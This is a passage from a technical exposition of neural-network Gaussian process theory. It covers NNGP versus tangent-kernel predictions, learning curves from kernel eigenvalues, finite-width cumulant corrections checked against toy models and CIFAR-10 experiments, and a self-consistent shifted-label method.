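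This is Gaussian process regression. The mean is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the test input and each training input, and is proportional to the labels. The variance doesn't depend on the labels. Neither property holds in the two-weight model, where doubling the label multiplied the mean by 3.5 and changed the variance.

The one-weight model is a Gaussian process at any width, so the formulas must reproduce its exact results. Its kernel is 0.4·x·x′ and its output noise variance is 0.2. At x = 1, the mean is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3 and the variance is 0.4 − 0.4²/0.6 = 0.133. At x = 2, K\* is 0.8 and K\*\* is 1.6, so the mean is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and the variance is 1.6 − 0.8²/0.6 = 0.53.

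Suppose we train the ReLU network with one hidden layer and K⁰(x, x) = 1 on a single example with label 1, with σ² = 0.2. At an input perpendicular to the training example, the predicted average output is 0.32/1.2 = 0.27. With three hidden layers it is 0.50, and for a linear model it is 0.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that, for a fixed training set, the exact posterior over functions converges to the Gaussian process posterior as width grows. This doesn't follow from the prior's Gaussian limit alone. They also tested finite networks on a small dataset using rejection sampling, which produces exact posterior samples, whereas earlier tests relied on samplers whose accuracy is hard to verify. Naveh and colleagues found the same convergence in networks trained with noise, and finite-width theory predicts the size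 of the remaining gap.

### Why noise-free training gives a different kernel

Very wide networks also follow a Gaussian process formula when they train without noise or weight decay, but with the neural tangent kernel Θ instead of K. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows why. In the infinite-width limit, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. The gradients of the output, and hence Θ, stay constant during training. The training errors then shrink exponentially, and the final output at a test input is

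f₀(x\*) + Θ\*Θ⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀ is the function the network computed before training. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, point out that this is a posterior mean with kernel Θ, zero output noise and the untrained network as the prior mean.

The two kernels differ because K describes random outputs and Θ describes how outputs respond to changes in the weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes Θ as the NNGP kernel plus a second channel built from the derivative of the activation. For one hidden layer without biases,

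Θ = K¹ + K⁰·c_w⟨φ′(u)φ′(u′)⟩.

The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. In the ReLU example, Θ is 1 + 1 = 2 between an input and itself and 0.32 between perpendicular inputs. After noise-free training on one example with label 1, the average output at the perpendicular input is 0.16, half the 0.32 predicted using K with zero output noise.

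After noise-free training, a single network's predictions also depend on its initialization. If the untrained network outputs 0.8 at the perpendicular input and 0 at the training input, its output at the perpendicular input ends at 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96, and more training doesn't change that. Only averaging over many initializations removes the 0.8. With noise and weight decay, the effect of the initialization fades, so the time average of one long run approaches the posterior mean for the NNGP kernel.

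The difference between the kernels depends on the learning rates. The tangent kernel formula above assumes scaling factors in the network, or equivalently a separate learning rate for each layer, so that all the layers contribute. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that without scaling factors and with a single learning rate, the first layer and the biases don't train in the infinite-width limit. In a network with one hidden layer, only the output weights then train, so Θ is proportional to K and both kernels give the same average prediction at zero noise.

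### From one kernel to the other during training

A network trained with weak noise passes through both predictions. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, derive an exact equation for its average output at infinite width. Their loss is half the summed squared error, and their weight decay is γ = T/σ_w², so the prior variance σ_w² stays fixed as the temperature falls. The average outputs f̄ on the training inputs satisfy

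f̄(s) = ∫₀ˢ D(s, s′)(y − f̄(s′)) ds′.

The neural dynamical kernel D(s, s′) measures how much the weight change caused by errors at an earlier time s′ still affects the output at time s. It is the average inner product of the output gradients at the two times, multiplied by exp(−γ(s − s′)) because weight decay gradually removes that change.

At low temperature, training has two phases:

- **Gradient-driven phase.** For a time that doesn't depend on T, noise and decay have almost no effect. D equals the tangent kernel, and differentiating the equation gives df̄/ds = Θ(y − f̄). The outputs approach the labels exponentially, and test outputs approach the tangent kernel's prediction.
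- **Diffusive phase.** Over a time of about σ_w²/T, noise and decay move the weights among the many settings that fit the data. The integral of D approaches K/T. A constant f̄ must then satisfy f̄ = K(y − f̄)/T, so f̄ = K(K + T·I)⁻¹y, which is Gaussian process regression with the output noise T that their loss implies.

With T = 0.001 and a prior variance of 1, the second phase lasts about 1,000 units of training time, or a million steps at η = 0.001, and continues long after the training loss has levelled off.

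The second phase can raise or lower accuracy. For networks with an S-shaped activation classifying two classes of CIFAR-10 images, the equation predicted 10% higher accuracy after the second phase than after the first when the initial weight variance was small and the prior variance was large. When the initial variance was large and the prior variance was small, it predicted 12% higher accuracy after the first phase than after the second. These figures come from solving the equation, not from training networks. Test error can also rise and fall before equilibrium. In linear networks the two kernels are proportional, so at low temperature the second phase changes the variance of the predictions but hardly changes their average.

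The hidden weights keep diffusing even at equilibrium. The training error stays low because the gradient keeps realigning the output weights with them. When Avidan and colleagues removed this gradient in their theory, the two sets of weights lost their alignment and performance fell.

### Output noise in the tangent kernel picture

The formula for noise-free training fits every label exactly, which is a poor choice if the labels contain errors. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues add a penalty (β/2)‖w − w₀‖² to half the summed squared error, where w₀ are the initial weights. Training without injected noise then ends at

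f₀(x\*) + Θ\*(Θ + βI)⁻¹(y − f₀),

so β acts as the output noise variance. Other researchers had already used this penalty on the assumption that wide networks stay close to their linear expansion. The earlier proofs of linearity didn't cover it, because they needed the training error to fall to zero, and with the penalty it doesn't. The new proof shows that the gradient of the penalized loss falls to zero exponentially instead, so the weights can't travel far.

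In the one-weight model with a penalty of ½(w − w₀)², the loss has no factor ½, so β is ½. Starting from w₀ = 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3, the same as weight decay. Starting from w₀ = 0.5, it gives 0.5 + 0.5/1.5 = 0.83, whereas weight decay still gives 2/3 because it pulls towards zero. The penalty therefore adds output noise, but the result still depends on the starting point. To remove that dependence, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues shift the network's output so that it starts from a chosen function, such as zero. A single training run then gives the posterior mean for the tangent kernel, but not the posterior variance. The outputs of networks trained from different random initializations have a Gaussian distribution, but its variance isn't the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ either.

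### Large training sets

Gaussian process regression requires inverting an n × n matrix, and the result depends on which training inputs happened to be drawn. With many examples, a simpler formula describes the average prediction. It uses the kernel's eigenfunctions ψᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, which satisfy

∫ K(x, x′)ψᵢ(x′)p(x′)dx′ = λᵢψᵢ(x),

where p is the density of the inputs. Any target function g is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients gᵢ. Under the prior, the coefficients fᵢ of the network's function are independent Gaussians with variances λᵢ, so the posterior mean minimises

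Σᵢ fᵢ²/(2λᵢ) + (1/2σ²)·Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − g(x_μ))².

For large n, the sum over training examples is close to n times an average over all inputs, which equals n·Σᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)². Each coefficient then has its own minimum, where fᵢ/λᵢ = (n/σ²)(gᵢ − fᵢ), and therefore

fᵢ = gᵢ·λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²/n).

This is the equivalent kernel formula. The network learns almost all of an eigenfunction if λᵢ is much larger than σ²/n, half of it if λᵢ = σ²/n, and almost none of it if λᵢ is much smaller.

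In *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks*, Cohen, Malka and Ringel calculate the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 50 dimensions. The eigenfunctions are polynomials, grouped by degree. For the tangent kernel of a network with four layers, the eigenvalues for degrees 0 to 3 are 3.19, 0.00727, 5.98 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.62 × 10⁻⁷, and the noise σ² is 0.018. The formula gives these learned fractions:

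| Examples n | σ²/n | Linear part | Quadratic part | Cubic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9998 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.99998 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Each higher degree of polynomial takes far more data to learn. The eigenvalues of one degree add up to at most the kernel's value K(x, x), and the number of independent polynomials of degree l grows like d^l, so each eigenvalue is at most of order d^(−l). Infinitely wide networks therefore strongly favor low-degree polynomials, which explains why they can generalize despite having more weights than examples.

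The formula needs a nonzero σ². Without noise it gives a perfect prediction after a single example, which is absurd.

### Learning curves and their tests

A learning curve shows how the expected test error falls as the training set grows. From the equivalent kernel formula, the error of the average prediction is the sum over i of

gᵢ²·[(σ²/n)/(λᵢ + σ²/n)]².

Cohen and colleagues derive the next term in an expansion in 1/n. To average over training sets, they let the number of examples vary randomly around n, which makes the integrals tractable and hardly changes the result. For inputs on a sphere, the new term has the same effect, to leading order, as raising σ² by the posterior variance of the output at a typical input, so the remaining uncertainty about the target acts like extra label noise.

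This correction can be large. At n = 1,000 in the example above, it lowers the learned fraction of the quadratic part from 0.25 to 0.14. If the linear and quadratic parts each make up half of the target's squared size, the expected error rises from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. At n = 10,000 the quadratic fraction falls only from 0.77 to 0.72.

Although noise-free training implies σ² = 0, the noise of 0.018 comes from approximating the kernel. The kernel is a power series in x·x′, which Cohen and colleagues cut off after the third power. Random vectors in 50 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the higher powers are tiny except when x = x′. There they add a constant to the diagonal of K, as output noise does. With injected noise, the higher powers don't need to be replaced this way, because the temperature already provides σ².

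Their main test used this network with two targets: a mix of linear and quadratic terms, and |w·x| for a random vector w. The corrected curves agreed closely with the measured ones. But the measured curves came from exact Gaussian process regression, so this agreement supports the approximation without showing that networks follow it. The correction also worked in a similar test with the NNGP kernel and nonzero noise, where it even reproduced an initial rise in error with very few examples.

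One experiment did train networks. It used 1,000 examples in ten dimensions and ReLU networks with one hidden layer and 16,384 neurons, trained without injected noise. Cohen and colleagues compared a standard choice of initial weight variances, 21 random choices, and the choice that minimised the predicted error:

| Initial weight variances | Measured test loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.307 | 0.307 |
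| Worst of 21 random choices | 0.413 | 0.406 |
| Median of 21 random choices | 0.313 | 0.316 |
| Best of 21 random choices | 0.175 | 0.198 |
| Optimised by the formula | 0.078 | 0.110 |

In about 30 seconds, the formula picked settings with a quarter of the standard loss, while training each network took 2.5 hours. It was least accurate for the best settings, where it overestimated the loss by 40%. The inputs were uniform and the target's makeup was known in advance, which is rarely true of real data.

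### What the infinite-width limit leaves out

The NNGP kernel depends on the architecture, the weight decay and the temperature, but not on the labels. The statistics of the hidden layers are therefore the same whatever targets the network is trained on, so it learns no features. Helias and colleagues explain that the prior penalizes changes to the kernel, and that this penalty grows in proportion to the width N because every hidden neuron contributes to it, whereas the influence of the data grows with the number of examples. If N goes to infinity with a fixed training set, the prior alone determines the kernel. The two-weight model is the opposite extreme, with a single hidden neuron whose weight u shifts easily in response to the label. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) shows that other ways of taking the infinite-width limit lead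 to kernels that do depend on the targets.

Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position of an image, which is called weight sharing. If an infinitely wide convolutional network has no pooling step to average the responses over positions, its kernel is exactly the same as that of a network with separate filters at every position. Without pooling, the last layer has a separate output weight for each position and channel. These weights are independent under the prior, so only products of responses at the same position contribute to the kernel. The average of such a product is the same whether or not different positions share a filter.

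Naveh and colleagues connect this to a CIFAR-10 accuracy gap of about 17 percentage points between ordinarily trained convolutional networks without pooling and their infinite-width counterparts. But ordinarily trained networks with separate filters performed about as well as their Gaussian processes. The benefit of weight sharing appears only in the terms of the prior that shrink as the number of channels grows.

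## Corrections for networks of finite width

The prior over outputs is exactly a Gaussian process only at infinite width. A network with a few hundred neurons per layer has a slightly different prior, and so a slightly different average output after training. If the difference is small, we can calculate it as a correction to Gaussian process regression. Naveh and colleagues derived this correction and compared it with trained networks.

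### Cumulants and the width

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … of a random number f are the coefficients in

ln⟨exp(tf)⟩ = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + κ₄t⁴/4! + …

The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures asymmetry, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are. If f has mean zero and a symmetric distribution,

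κ₄ = ⟨f⁴⟩ − 3⟨f²⟩².

For a Gaussian, the logarithm is exactly quadratic in t, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero.

The cumulants of independent random numbers add, and multiplying a random number by c multiplies its r-th cumulant by c^r. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of N independent terms aᵢφ(wᵢ·x). The prior variance of aᵢ is c_a/N, so each term is 1/√N times a number whose distribution doesn't depend on N. The r-th cumulant of one term is therefore proportional to N^(−r/2), and that of the sum to N^(1−r/2). As N grows, the variance stays fixed, the fourth cumulant shrinks as 1/N and the sixth as 1/N². All odd cumulants vanish because the distribution of aᵢ is symmetric about zero.

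In the two-weight model, the prior variance of the output at x = 1 is K = 0.16. The output's fourth moment is the product of the fourth moments of u and v, (3 × 0.4²)² = 0.2304, so its fourth cumulant is 0.2304 − 3 × 0.16² = 0.1536, or 6K². With N hidden neurons and the same K, the fourth cumulant falls to 0.1536/N.

For several inputs, the fourth cumulant becomes a function of four of them:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = ⟨f₁f₂f₃f₄⟩ − K₁₂K₃₄ − K₁₃K₂₄ − K₁₄K₂₃,

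where fᵢ is the output at xᵢ and Kᵢⱼ is the kernel at xᵢ and xⱼ. For one hidden layer this equals

U = (c_a²/N)·[⟨φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₂⟩⟨φ₃φ₄⟩ + the same difference for the other two pairings],

where φᵢ is the response of a single hidden neuron to xᵢ. The prior at finite width is a mixture of Gaussians with different kernels. U adds up the covariances between the entries of this random kernel, so it measures how much the kernel varies from one draw of hidden weights to another.

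For the activation φ(z) = z², U is a polynomial in the inner products of the inputs. For the ReLU, Naveh and colleagues expand ⟨φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄⟩ in powers of those inner products. The series converges for random high-dimensional inputs, which are nearly perpendicular, but it can fail to converge if the same input appears more than once among the four. In deeper networks, K and U for each layer can be computed from those of the previous layer by averaging over at most four Gaussian variables.

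*Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (2019) had already found that deviations from a Gaussian process scale roughly as 1/N. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (Yaida, 2019) derived the layer-by-layer recursion for U and a first correction to the Bayesian prediction, but didn't connect either to networks trained with noise. For ReLU networks without biases and with c_w = 2, Yaida's result for a single input gives κ₄ = 15K²(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + …), with one term for each hidden layer. A network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons each therefore deviates from a Gaussian as much as one with a single hidden layer of 100, and the corrections are small only if the depth is much smaller than the width.

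### The corrected prior

The function ⟨exp(itf)⟩ is the Fourier transform of the density of f. If κ₄ is the only cumulant beyond the variance that matters, this function is that of a Gaussian times exp(κ₄t⁴/24), which is about 1 + κ₄t⁴/24 for small κ₄. Transforming back turns t⁴ into a fourth derivative with respect to f. The fourth derivative of a Gaussian is the same Gaussian times a polynomial, so

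P₀(f) ≈ G(f)·[1 + (κ₄/24K²)·(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)], with z = f/√K,

where G is the Gaussian density with variance K. Statisticians call this an Edgeworth expansion. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) points out that the correction leaves the total probability and the variance unchanged and raises the fourth moment by κ₄. The polynomial is positive for |z| below 0.74 and above 2.33, and negative in between. Like the exact prior of the two-weight model, the corrected prior therefore has more probability near zero and in the tails than a Gaussian, and less at intermediate values.

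Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, bounds the error of such expansions, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and approximate distributions assign to the same event. For the Gaussian limit, the error is at most of order 1/N. Including enough further terms lowers it to order 1/N², 1/N³ or any higher power, and matching lower bounds show that these rates can't be improved in general. The same rates hold for the posterior if the likelihood is bounded, as it is for squared error. The theorems hold for a fixed set of inputs, and their constants depend on the number of inputs and on the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' kernel matrix. With many inputs, the network may therefore need to be wide before the rates become useful.

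### The corrected mean and variance

With a single training example, the corrected mean follows from the evidence p(y). Differentiating

p(y) ∝ ∫ P₀(f)·exp(−(y − f)²/(2σ²)) df

with respect to y brings down a factor (f − y)/σ², so the posterior mean is exactly

⟨f⟩ = y + σ²·d ln p(y)/dy.

The output noise adds σ² to the variance of the label and nothing to the fourth cumulant, so p(y) has the same form as the corrected prior, with K + σ² in place of K. Keeping only terms of first order in κ₄ gives

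⟨f⟩ ≈ yK/(K + σ²) + (κ₄σ²/6)·[y³/(K + σ²)⁴ − 3y/(K + σ²)³].

The Gaussian process prediction comes first. The correction has one term proportional to y³ and one proportional to y.

With n training examples, the same structure holds for any test input x\*. Let M = (K + σ²I)⁻¹, ỹ = My and k = MK\*ᵀ, with K and K\* as in Gaussian process regression. The posterior mean is

f̄(x\*) ≈ K\*My + (1/6)·Σ Ũ\*_{αβγ}·(ỹ_αỹ_βỹ_γ − 3M_{αβ}ỹ_γ),

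where the sum runs over all triples of training examples, and

Ũ\*_{αβγ} = U(x\*, x_α, x_β, x_γ) − Σ_δ k_δ·U(x_δ, x_α, x_β, x_γ).

If x_α, x_β and x_γ are fixed, U is a function of its first input alone. The sum over δ is the Gaussian process's prediction of that function at x\* from its values at the training inputs, so Ũ\* is the prediction error.

The linear term acts like a small change to the kernel. The cubic term has no counterpart in Gaussian process regression. It allows the response to a label to depend on the label's size, as in the exact two-weight model.

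The variance of the output at x\* changes by

½·Σ Ũ\*\*_{αβ}·(ỹ_αỹ_β − M_{αβ}),

where Ũ\*\*_{αβ} = U(x\*, x\*, x_α, x_β) − Σ_γ k_γ·[U(x\*, x_α, x_β, x_γ) + Ũ\*_{αβγ}]. Unlike the Gaussian process variance, this contains products of two labels.

### The formula on the two-weight model

The two-weight model has a single hidden neuron, so it is the hardest test of an expansion in 1/N. With K = 0.16, κ₄ = 0.1536 and σ² = 0.2, the formulas give the following results at x = 1. The exact values come from the integral over the hidden weight.

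| Output at x = 1 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, Gaussian process | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Mean, first-order correction | 0.420 | 2.67 |
| Mean, exact | 0.41 | 1.42 |
| Variance, Gaussian process | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Variance, first-order correction | 0.206 | 0.755 |
| Variance, exact | 0.146 | 0.214 |

For y = 1, the correction removes most of the error in the mean, but this is partly luck, because the cubic term (0.305) and the linear term (−0.329) nearly cancel. The corrected variance is about as far above the exact value as the Gaussian process variance is below it.

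For y = 2, the cubic term grows eightfold while the linear term doubles, and the corrected mean is 2.67. The model cannot produce this value because its average output lies between zero and the label for every hidden weight u.

The first-order approximation of ln p(y) causes the failure. The corrected evidence is the Gaussian evidence times a factor 1 + ε, and the approximation replaces ln(1 + ε) with ε. This is tolerable for y = 1, where ε is −0.29, but badly wrong for y = 2, where ε is 2.95. Keeping the factor 1 + ε intact and putting the corrected prior directly into Bayes' rule, as Celli's posterior theorem does, gives means of 0.41 and 1.34, which are much closer to the exact values.

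At this width, however, the corrected prior isn't a true probability distribution, because it is negative for outputs with absolute value between 0.50 and 0.84. Adding the next term, which contains the sixth cumulant, makes it negative at zero as well, where the exact density is infinite. More terms don't always help at a fixed width, even though each one improves the approximation as N grows.

### When the expansion is reliable

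In the widened two-weight model with N hidden neurons, both corrections to the mean shrink by a factor of N. For y = 2 and N = 100, the mean changes by 0.018, or 2% of the Gaussian process prediction, so the first-order formula is safe to use. When the correction is as large as the prediction, the omitted terms are probably large too.

Labels that are unlikely under the prior also require wider networks, because the cubic term grows with the cube of a label's distance from zero, measured in standard deviations. Under the Gaussian process, a label has standard deviation √(0.16 + 0.2) = 0.6, so y = 1 is 1.7 standard deviations from zero and y = 2 is 3.3.

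With many training examples, N alone is no longer the right yardstick. For a linear hidden layer, inserting U into the general formula gives a linear term that contains the factor

tr[K(K + σ²I)⁻¹]/N.

The trace counts the directions in which the data outweigh the output noise. It can come close to n, so the linear term can be of relative order n/N instead of 1/N. The cubic term contains yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹K(K + σ²I)⁻¹y/N, which is equally large on average if the labels are typical draws from the prior, so the two factors largely cancel. They don't cancel if the labels are much larger or smaller than expected under the prior.

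In this linear case, both terms are also proportional to σ², so they vanish without output noise if the kernel matrix is invertible. This agrees with Yaida's finding that the first correction to the mean is zero in deep linear networks fitted to exact labels.

A direct test of whether the expansion applies is to compare the fluctuations of the kernel with the kernel itself. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) does this for networks with random hidden weights, where only the output weights are trained. It measures the size of (K + ridge)⁻¹ΔK, where ΔK is the difference between one network's kernel matrix and the average one, and the ridge corresponds to σ². The widths ranged from 256 to 2,048 and the ridge from 0.001 to 1. At the smallest ridge, this size exceeded one in every draw for at least one width, while at a ridge of 1 it never did. Across all settings, its average had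 a rank correlation of 0.95 with the error that remained in the test loss after a second-order correction. The expansion can thus fail for a network with 2,048 neurons and almost no output noise, yet work for one with 256 neurons and more noise.

In the two-weight model, the corresponding ratio is 0.63 at width 1 and 0.063 at width 100. It doesn't depend on the label, so it can't be used to distinguish y = 1 from y = 2. A small ratio is necessary for a reliable correction, but large labels can still make the correction unreliable.

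Other methods don't expand around the Gaussian process. For example, Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (*Beyond NNGP*, 2026) calculate how improbable each kernel is in a wide network and use the data to select among them. Naveh and Ringel keep all the cumulants of the prior.

### Fully connected networks on a quadratic target

Naveh and colleagues first tested the correction on networks with one hidden layer and either the activation φ(z) = z² or the ReLU. The inputs were random points on a sphere of radius 4 in d = 16 dimensions. The target was y = xᵀAx, where A was a fixed matrix with random Gaussian entries. A quadratic form in 16 variables has 136 free coefficients, so the n = 110 training examples couldn't determine the target. The output noise σ² was 0.2.

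For each width, they calculated the mean squared difference between the networks' average outputs and each theory's predictions, divided by the squared network output.

For both activations, the squared difference between the networks and the Gaussian process was proportional to 1/N² above a width N of about 500, as expected if the difference itself is proportional to 1/N. Below that width, higher-order terms in 1/N became visible.

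The first-order correction reduced the squared gap for the quadratic activation by a further factor of more than ten. This improvement is stronger evidence for the theory than the convergence to the Gaussian process, because the correction has no adjustable parameters and depends only on the architecture, the training settings and the data. If the runs had settled into a distribution noticeably different from the posterior, for instance because the steps were too large or the runs too short, there would be no reason for the difference to match the calculated fourth cumulant.

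At widths below about 100, the correction increased the gap. The same kind of failure occurs in the two-weight model, but in the quadratic network, with 110 examples, it appears at a much larger width. This crossover is close to N = n, as one would expect from the factor n/N, but an experiment with a single value of n can't confirm that rule.

### Dependence on the amount of training data

The correction is small with very few examples, largest at an intermediate number and small again with many. The widened two-weight model shows this pattern if it trains on n copies of the example x = 1, y = 1. Copying an example n times has the same effect as dividing the output noise by n. For N = 100 and T = 0.4:

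| Copies n | Gaussian process output | Distance from the label | First-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | −0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0012 | 0.00004 |

The prior still dominates with one copy, but the likelihood dominates with many, and the likelihood is the same for networks of every width. From about 100 copies on, the correction is a nearly constant 3% of the distance between the Gaussian process output and the label.

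To show this for general data, Naveh and colleagues replaced the sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, as in the equivalent kernel formula. The resulting correction depends on the target g only through g − f̄_GP, the error of the Gaussian process at infinite width, so it is zero if the Gaussian process predicts the target perfectly.

The dependence on n follows from the cubic term, which contains three factors of (n/σ²)(g − f̄_GP). If the target is a sum of finitely many eigenfunctions of the kernel, the error g − f̄_GP shrinks as σ²/n for large n, so these factors stop changing. The remaining factor, the Gaussian process's error in predicting U, falls as n grows. Naveh and colleagues had no such derivation for the linear term, but their numerical results suggest the same scaling.

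They also evaluated the correction for quadratic targets at several input dimensions and noise levels. The correction grew in proportion to n when n was small, then declined. At large n, both the correction and the Gaussian process's error fell as 1/n. Finite width therefore matters most when the data have begun to constrain the network but don't yet determine the function.

This calculation keeps only the first-order correction in 1/N and then increases n. It doesn't cover training sets that grow with the width, where terms in higher powers of n/N can matter. It also doesn't show that a narrow network trained on a large dataset behaves like a Gaussian process.

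### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

The second experiment used a much deeper network on CIFAR-10 images. It had six convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, no pooling, and a fully connected layer before the ten outputs, one per class. Each label was a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and the loss was the squared error. The network's width is its number of channels, C.

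The main figure shows networks trained on 10 images and tested on 2,000. As the theory predicts, the squared gap between their average outputs and the Gaussian process's predictions fell as 1/C², where C is the number of channels. Finite networks also came closer to the true labels than the Gaussian process did, and this advantage shrank as C grew.

An appendix repeats the comparison with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, balanced across the classes. At the largest number of channels, the slope of the squared gap on a logarithmic plot was −1.77 instead of −2, so these networks were close to, but not fully in, the range where the leading correction dominates. Their test error rose towards that of the Gaussian process as channels were added. In the convolutional experiments, the network and Gaussian process matched most closely at 112 channels, where the mean squared difference was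 about 0.007, compared with a variance of about 25 for the outputs without any data.

Ten training images are enough to test the 1/C² law, and they are a favorable case because n is far below the number of channels. The experiment with ten images also shows that the correspondence between noisy training and the posterior extends beyond networks with one hidden layer. But ten images provide only one example per class on average, so the result is weak evidence of how well the networks classify photographs in general. The run with 1,000 images is more informative about performance, though it still uses a small fraction of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Both experiments compared the networks with the Gaussian process and not with the first-order correction, so the only evidence for the tenfold improvement comes from the quadratic network with one hidden layer.

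The fourth cumulant, U, may explain the advantage of finite convolutional networks. Unlike the infinite-width kernel, U depends on whether different positions in the image share a filter, because it contains products of responses at two positions in the same channel. In a convolutional network, the same random filter produces both responses, so they are correlated. If each position has its own filter, the responses are independent and the average of the product splits into a product of kernels. There are only C same-channel terms, each with a weight of order 1/C², so the difference is of order 1/C and disappears in the infinite-width limit.

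Naveh and colleagues argue that the shared filters make the prior better suited to natural images, and that this improves the predictions. They expect the test error under their training rule to fall as channels are added, up to some best width, and then to rise towards the Gaussian process's error. In some experiments with ordinary training, accuracy instead levelled off as the network widened and stayed above that of the Gaussian process. Those experiments used large learning rates, stopped training early and selected the best architecture from a scan, so finite width may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy.

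## The shifted-target method for large training sets

Each term of the 1/N expansion contains sums over the training examples. A single example changes a wide network's average output only slightly, but the changes add up, and with enough data the supposedly small correction becomes larger than the prediction it corrects. Naveh and Ringel's method doesn't expand in 1/N.

### How the small effects add up

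Suppose the widened two-weight model has N = 100 hidden neurons and takes a vector as input instead of a single number. We train it on n perpendicular inputs of length 1, each labelled 1 or −1, with K = 0.16 and σ² = 0.2 as before. The fourth cumulant adds a correction to the predicted output at each training input. Each training example increases this correction by 1.2% of the kernel's contribution. The correction is negligible with one example, but with 100 examples it is 123% of the kernel's contribution.

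*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* derives how the first-order correction scales in general. Its cubic part is proportional to n²/N times the cube of the Gaussian process's error, so it stays small as n grows only if that error falls faster than n^(−2/3), or the squared error faster than n^(−4/3). Targets made of a few eigenfunctions meet this condition because their error falls as 1/n, which is why the correction declined at large n in the previous section's calculations. Most learning curves are flatter. The review cites measurements in which the loss falls roughly as 1/n at best, and with exponents between 0.26 and 0.58 when the training set is too small to resolve the target. When the loss falls this slowly, adding data at a fixed width eventually makes the expansion useless.

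Widening the network as the training set grows doesn't necessarily shrink the correction. If the number of weights in a deep network grows in proportion to n, the width grows only as √n. The correction then stays the same size if the loss falls as 1/n, and grows if the loss falls more slowly.

### Gaussian process regression on shifted labels

Naveh and Ringel keep every cumulant of the prior. In exchange, they assume that sums over the training set contain so many terms that their random fluctuations hardly matter. The central quantities are the scaled training errors,

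e_μ = (y_μ − f̄_μ)/σ²,

where f̄_μ is the average output at training input x_μ. This is the force that the loss exerts on that output, in units of the temperature. In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the vector of these errors is e = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The derivation starts from the logarithm of the prior's generating function,

𝒞(t) = ln⟨exp(t₁f₁ + … + t_n f_n)⟩,

whose expansion coefficients are the cumulants. The prior over outputs is a Fourier transform of exp(𝒞), so we can write the posterior as an integral over the outputs f and one auxiliary variable t_μ for each example. The outputs now appear only in linear and quadratic terms, and integrating them out leaves an integral over t of

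exp(𝒞(t) + (σ²/2)·Σ t_μ² − Σ t_μ y_μ).

The average of t_μ under this integral is exactly e_μ. Everything up to this point is exact. The approximation is to replace t by its value at the saddle point, where the exponent's derivatives vanish:

y_μ = σ²e_μ + ∂𝒞/∂t_μ, evaluated at t = e.

In words, each label equals the remaining error plus the network's average output. The second cumulant contributes Ke to that output. Moving everything else to the left-hand side gives

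(K + σ²I)e = y − Δg,

Δg_ν = (1/3!)·Σ κ₄(x_ν, x_α, x_β, x_γ)·e_α e_β e_γ + (1/5!)·Σ κ₆(x_ν, …)·e_α e_β e_γ e_δ e_ε + …

This is Gaussian process regression with the labels shifted by Δg. Here κ₄ is the fourth cumulant U of the previous section, κ₆ is the sixth cumulant, and the sums run over all combinations of training examples. Each further cumulant has another factor of 1/N, but its term also has two more sums over the data, so a high-order term can matter as much as the first. If the prior isn't symmetric about zero, the series also has terms with odd cumulants, starting with (1/2!)·Σ κ₃·e_α e_β.

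The average output at a test input x\* follows from the same errors:

f̄(x\*) = K\*e + Δg\*,

where Δg\* is the series above with x\* in place of x_ν.

The shift depends on the errors, and the errors depend on the shift, so the calculation has to find values that agree with each other:

1. Calculate the kernel and the higher cumulants of the prior for the training inputs and the test input.
2. Start with Δg = 0, which gives the errors of the Gaussian process.
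3. Insert the errors into the series to get a new Δg.
4. Subtract Δg from the labels, repeat the regression to get new errors, and return to step 3 until nothing changes.
5. Use the final errors to predict the test output.

Plain repetition can fail if the starting errors are too large for the series to converge, and an equation solver is then safer.

If we stop after one round and keep only κ₄ in the series, the method gives exactly the cubic term of the first-order correction. It misses the linear term, which comes from fluctuations of t around the saddle point. The method leaves out the effects of these fluctuations but includes, to all orders in 1/N, the effects that grow fastest with the labels.

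### The equation for the two-weight model

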